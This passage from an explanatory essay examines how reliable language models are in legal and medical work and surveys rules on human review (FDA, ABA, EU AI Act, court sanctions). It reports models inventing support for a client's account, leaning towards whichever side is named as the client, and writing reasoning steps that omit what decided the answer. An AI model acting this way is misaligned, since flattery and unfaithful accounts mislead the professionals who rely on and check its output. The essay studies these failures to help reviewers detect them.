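| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A question counts as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differs, so a lawyer who asks twice will see a conflict less often than these figures suggest. If a question splits 19 to 1, two answers would conflict about one time in ten. Many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had splits close to 19 to 1.

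The researchers also tested o1, a reasoning model, on 50 of the questions. Its answers were unstable on 14 of them (28%), with a margin of error of 12 points. That is probably better than GPT-4o but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. The comparison puts o1 at a slight disadvantage, because OpenAI had fixed its randomness at a higher level. Even so, a long chain of thought did not guarantee a stable answer.

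A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In one case, the law required that a restriction on commercial speech be no more extensive than necessary. The models sometimes answered that the restriction met this standard and sometimes that it didn't. A lawyer who checked either answer against the authorities would have found nothing wrong, and she would have needed a second answer to see how close the question was.

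### Rewording a question about insurance

Lawyers and judges also ask models what an ordinary person would understand by a word in a contract. A US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, did this for "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. Jonathan Choi tested the method by having models answer five legal questions, each paraphrased 2,000 times, and found that the answers depended considerably on how the question was worded.

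In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked about each scenario in nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you disagree that John is covered". All nine wordings led to the same judgement in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. For one version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, the share of scenarios it judged covered changed by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree with changed from "covered" to "not covered".

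This is a hard test, since people also get confused by questions like "do you disagree that John is not covered?" But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were consistent in only a third of cases. GPT-4 did better than most, with at least eight of its nine judgements agreeing in 68 of the 138 scenarios.

The study provides little evidence about reasoning models. Most of the models tested were small, some had no training in following instructions, and all are now old. The researchers also took each judgement from the probabilities of the first word of the answer, so the models could not work through a double negative in writing. The results are best read as a reason to avoid asking for only a yes or no.

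### Naming a side

Lawyers often get the facts of a case from their client. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated legal consultations, found that models can accept the client's account as a premise and then look for law to support it. They sometimes invented support that was not in the account. Advice can sound helpful and answer everything the client asked even if the model never tested the client's story, so the benchmark compares the advice with the court record.

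Suppose a buyer says the seller never told her about a damp wall, and the model writes a well-argued claim for misrepresentation. The rules it cites may all be correct, but the claim could still fail if the file contains a survey that mentions the damp and has the buyer's signature on it. The lawyer has to check the client's account against the file as well as the law the model cites.

Assigning a role can have a similar effect. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) examines summaries by models told to act as, for example, a defence attorney. It argues that the main risk is that models include legally relevant facts selectively, rather than simple flattery. Such selection would be an error of omission, the kind lay readers noticed least often in the study by Park and colleagues.

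The order in which a model reads the two sides of a dispute can also change its answer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes after reading arguments from both parties, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. This substantially affected the outcomes, including those from reasoning models. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model leaned towards the party presented first. Claude Haiku leaned towards the second, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Some reversals reflected a consistent lean, but others showed only that the answers were unstable under small changes.

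Models ignore some irrelevant details. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) varied the precedent and the details that might arouse sympathy for a party. GPT-4o, now an old model, followed precedent and was not swayed by sympathy, while professional judges in the same experiment showed the opposite pattern. So a lawyer can't assume that what biases a person will bias a model, or the reverse.

### Asking the question from each side

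A lawyer can test for some of these effects on her own case. Suppose a driver skidded on an icy, unlit road and hit a pedestrian. He was driving at 35 miles an hour where the limit was 40, and his tyres were worn. The lawyer, who acts for the pedestrian, wants to know whether a court would find the driver negligent. She asks in three ways:

1. "Would a court probably find the driver negligent?"
2. "I act for the pedestrian. Would a court probably find the driver negligent?"
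3. "I act for the driver. Would a court probably find the driver negligent?"

She puts each version in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, and gives the same facts in the same order. Each time she asks for a prediction rather than one side's best argument, because the best arguments for the pedestrian and the driver should differ anyway.

| Neutral | For the pedestrian | For the driver | Likely reading |
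|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Negligent | Negligent | Naming the client did not change the answer |
| Negligent | Negligent | Not negligent | The model gave way when the driver was the client |
| Not negligent | Negligent | Not negligent | The model gave way when the pedestrian was the client |
| Either | Not negligent | Negligent | The model leaned against the client |
| Varies when repeated | Varies when repeated | Varies when repeated | The answer is unstable, whoever the client is |

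One answer to each version is not enough to tell these patterns apart. If *p* is the probability that the model answers "negligent", and naming a client has no effect, then:

- chance that one answer for each side favours that side's client = *p* × (1 − *p*), at most 1 in 4
- chance that three answers for each side all favour that side's client = *p*³ × (1 − *p*)³, at most 1 in 64

If all six answers favor the client, the reason is probably which side the client is on. Each version of the question also needs to be repeated to check whether its answer is stable. If a model answers "negligent" 70% of the time, three runs will all give the same answer about 37% of the time, which could make an unstable answer look settled.

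The lawyer learns more by comparing the steps. Suppose the steps written for the pedestrian rely on the worn tyres and the ice, while those written for the driver mention his speed but not the tyres. She can then correct the omission using the file, and look up whether keeping below the speed limit is legally enough when the road is icy. If the answers agree but give different reasons, she still has to decide which reasons the evidence supports before she puts any in a letter.

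A doctor weighing two diagnoses can also suggest each one to the model in turn, but she should ask a neutral question first and give that answer the most weight. If the model then gives whichever diagnosis she suggests, its answers depend on her wording and don't show which diagnosis is right. The two sets of steps may still help her, because each lists findings in favour of one diagnosis, which she can check against the patient's record.

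Agreement across all the versions shows only that the changes the lawyer tried did not affect the answer. In the limitation case, a model with the wrong rule would repeat its mistake whichever party she acts for. If she leaves the discovery date out of every version, every answer will lack it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all 20 times to 89.4% of the appeal questions, all of which had divided judges. Overall, it sided with the court only slightly more often than chance. GPT-4o and Claude also agreed with each other 79% of the time, far more often than either agreed with the court.

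## What professional rules require of the reviewer

A lawyer must check what she files in court, though asking a model her question from each side is optional. US medical law and the EU's AI Act also have rules that depend on human review. All these rules assume that a professional can usefully check a machine's output, but they differ in what she is supposed to check.

### Software that a doctor can review for herself

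The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software, so its makers need not meet device requirements such as clearance before sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
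2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A product that fails the first criterion is a device, however good its written steps are. GPT-4 worked from CT and MRI scans in the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, and a product that did the same would fail it. A model that worked only from a radiologist's written report might be exempt.

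The fourth criterion assumes that a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, but "basis" could mean either the evidence for it or the process that produced it. FDA's advice covers both. FDA recommends that developers identify the patient data the software needs, describe how they built and validated the algorithm, report the results of clinical studies, and alert the doctor to missing data. It also says that understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient" will help the doctor, for instance how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline.

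If a program applies a guideline by fixed rules, its developer can show exactly how it did so. Hint tests show that a language model's written steps can omit what decided the answer, though they may look like the same kind of account. A doctor could still use the steps and the cited guideline to judge whether the evidence supports the recommendation, but she could not be sure that she had reviewed how the model reached it.

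The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to do, not what doctors do with it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test usability, but its recommendations do not include measuring how often doctors catch wrong advice.

A prioritized list of options meets the third criterion, but a single specific diagnosis normally does not. The criterion therefore favours the format that led Spitzer's radiologists to follow wrong diagnoses most often. That comparison was imperfect and involved scans, so it doesn't prove that lists are the wrong choice for exempt software. It does give reason to doubt that a list protects a doctor's independent judgement.

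### Decisions that leave no time for review

FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Its 2022 guidance treated urgency under the third criterion. According to the law firm Covington's analysis of the 6 January version, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed.

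The move still has a practical effect. FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions can't benefit because it fails the fourth criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, gives paired examples.

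| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

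Hospitals may still use software in the right-hand column, but it remains subject to FDA's oversight.

Covington points out that FDA has not said exactly when a decision becomes time-critical. FDA's examples depend on how urgent the decision is, not on how busy the doctor is. FDA says a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure is exempt partly because the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", though a busy doctor may not have that time.

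The FDA says that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing one conference paper from 2004. More recent experiments with hurried pathologists and lay people partly support this claim. But time and training do not guarantee good review, as the trials of physicians trained in AI showed.

### What a lawyer has to verify

In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association (ABA) applies its model rules of conduct for lawyers to generative AI. As Williams explains, lawyers must reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and verify its output. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", and they may draw on other people's expertise.

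Courts add their own duties. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports the filing. Since June 2026, New York's courts have also had a model rule on AI that individual judges may adopt. It requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI to review it carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material.

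These duties concern the document and its authorities, not the model's reasoning. A lawyer could fulfil them without reading any of the chain of thought, so they are closest to the view that experts should check sources. But a search for fabricated material would not reveal the missing discovery date in the limitation case. The lawyer would have to go back to the file for it under her broader duties of competence and careful review.

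*From Hallucination to Sanctions* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in a New York trademark lawsuit, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, he filed a response with another false citation, and then a proposed reply brief with one more.

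In February 2026, Judge Failla found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith and entered default judgment against his client. She later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She did not object to using AI for legal research and writing. She held that he would have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases without reading them, even if she fully believed his explanation. Three AI reviews could not replace that reading, and presumably a convincing set of written steps could not either.

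Reviewers still have this duty when they are short of time. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports a Delaware case in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute, but accepted responsibility. The judge fined only the other two. The FDA, by contrast, treats a lack of time as a reason to regulate the software.

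### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act puts the first duty on the system's provider, who must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for problems
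- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The article does not require the system to write out its reasoning, or require any steps it does write out to be faithful. A reasoning summary might count as an interpretation tool, but a reviewer could understand the text correctly and still not learn what decided the answer.

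Requiring awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since faulty advice lowered the scores even of physicians with AI training in Qazi's study. For some remote biometric identification systems, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it sets no such rule for a doctor reviewing a diagnosis.

The high-risk category includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, but a law firm's drafting assistant is not high-risk merely because a lawyer uses it. The category also included many AI medical devices when the Act was passed. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as assistance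 to judges, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. So there is no record yet of how well these duties work in practice.

### Duties without measurements

In July 2026, Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argued that no body of evidence supports the legal duties concerning AI. A lawyer deciding how much to check needs to know how often a tool fails at her task, how serious the failures are and how likely she is to catch them. New York's rules and guidance call for such evidence, but the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

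Without that evidence, Williams argues, institutions rely on procedures such as training, written policies and certificates of review. In one Mississippi case, a lawyer filed invented material even though the law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Approval can also mislead. When New York's court administration approves an AI tool for staff, the approval means that the tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task.

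The gap makes Opinion 512's allowance for earlier testing hard to use. A lawyer who has found a model reliable at summarizing short letters still knows little about whether it can draft an argument from 40 long documents, and a new version of the model may perform differently even on letters. If she can't justify checking less, the checking may take most of the time the model saved her.

Williams is right that lawyers can't look up these figures for most tools and tasks, but researchers can collect them. The trial of cited recommendations in debt cases measured, for one tool and one checklist, how often students accepted correct findings and caught wrong ones.

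### How sampling measures accepted work

Williams contrasts AI drafting with electronic document review, where lawyers do have accepted ways to measure errors. In a large lawsuit, software sorts documents into those that are relevant and those that are not. Lawyers then label a sample themselves and estimate two rates:

- recall = relevant documents the software selected ÷ all relevant documents
- precision = relevant documents the software selected ÷ all documents it selected

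US courts have accepted this method for more than a decade. It works because the set of documents is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and courts judge the search by its error rate rather than expecting perfection.

The same idea can test work that reviewers have already accepted. Suppose a firm's lawyers accepted 2,000 citations from a model over three months. A partner draws some at random and checks each one against the judgment it cites. If 5% of the citations were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks would be about 0.95ⁿ. She needs enough checks to make that chance 5% or less:

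- 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So she must check 59 of the 2,000 accepted citations. If all 59 are correct, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 2,000 are wrong, which could still mean almost 100 wrong citations. To lower that limit to 1%, she would have to check 299 and find no errors.

Finding one error among the 59 would not show that the error rate is above 5%. Even if only 2% of the accepted citations were wrong, a sample of 59 would contain at least one error about 70% of the time. A partner who wants to allow for one error should plan to check 93 citations from the start.

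The calculation assumes that she notices every error in the sample. If she notices only half of them, 59 clean checks support an upper bound of 10% on the true error rate, and she would need 119 for a bound of 5%. The sample must also be random, because errors may cluster later in a brief, and checking only the first few pages could miss them.

A clean sample shows that the accepted work is good, but not that the lawyers reviewed it well. A careless reviewer will pass this test if the model rarely makes mistakes. To find out whether she catches errors, the firm has to check a batch before she reviews it or plant errors for her to find. It would also have to sample the citations she rejected to learn how many were correct.

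Williams doubts that sampling can work for AI drafting as it did for document review. Checking a generated argument can take as much work as writing it, each document is unique, and a low error rate may not be good enough. The last point applies especially to court filings, where a judge will not excuse an invented case just because the other citations are right.

The claim that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents is too broad. Unique briefs may still contain hundreds of comparable claims, such as that a given page supports a given statement, and a firm can check a sample of these. Worledge and colleagues did something similar with human work in their audit of default judgments. Sampling is much less useful for errors that are hard to define or find, such as a missing argument. The firm would also have to repeat the sampling when the model or the type of work changed.

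### The case for a duty that nobody has measured

A duty to verify can be useful even if nobody knows how many errors it prevents, because it settles who is responsible. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system has no legal agency. The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its content, whichever tool drafted it. If she could blame the model, a client or opponent harmed by an invented case might have nobody to hold accountable.

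The lawyer also has choices that the people affected by her work do not. She can decline the task, do it without AI, use the model only for parts she can check, or check everything. Making her responsible gives her a reason to choose carefully, and she knows whether she has read a case she cites, even without an industry-wide error rate. Restrepo and colleagues note that courts have sanctioned lawyers for false AI citations under existing duties. In the New York trademark case, the judge could see that the lawyer had failed to read the cited cases without knowing how often the model invented them.

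Williams accepts part of this. He holds that a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for it, and that the certificate does not show she was right to rely on the tool. But he objects to treating the review as sufficient protection. These positions are compatible because a rule can assign blame fairly and still prevent few mistakes.

It is unclear whether the duty prevents many errors. Williams cites a database that lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal matters, but without knowing how many filings used AI, we can't tell whether lawyers are becoming more careful. Sanctions also work best against errors that an opponent or judge can easily find, such as an invented case. They may never notice an overlooked discovery date. And the penalty may fall on someone who had no part in the checking, as when the New York lawyer's client lost by default.

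The argument is weakest for people who represent themselves. Where a New York judge has adopted the model rule, these litigants must review and certify AI-assisted filings as lawyers do. A tenant facing eviction may have no help with her defence other than AI and no training in reading case law. The duty makes clear that she is responsible for a false citation but does not help her recognize one.
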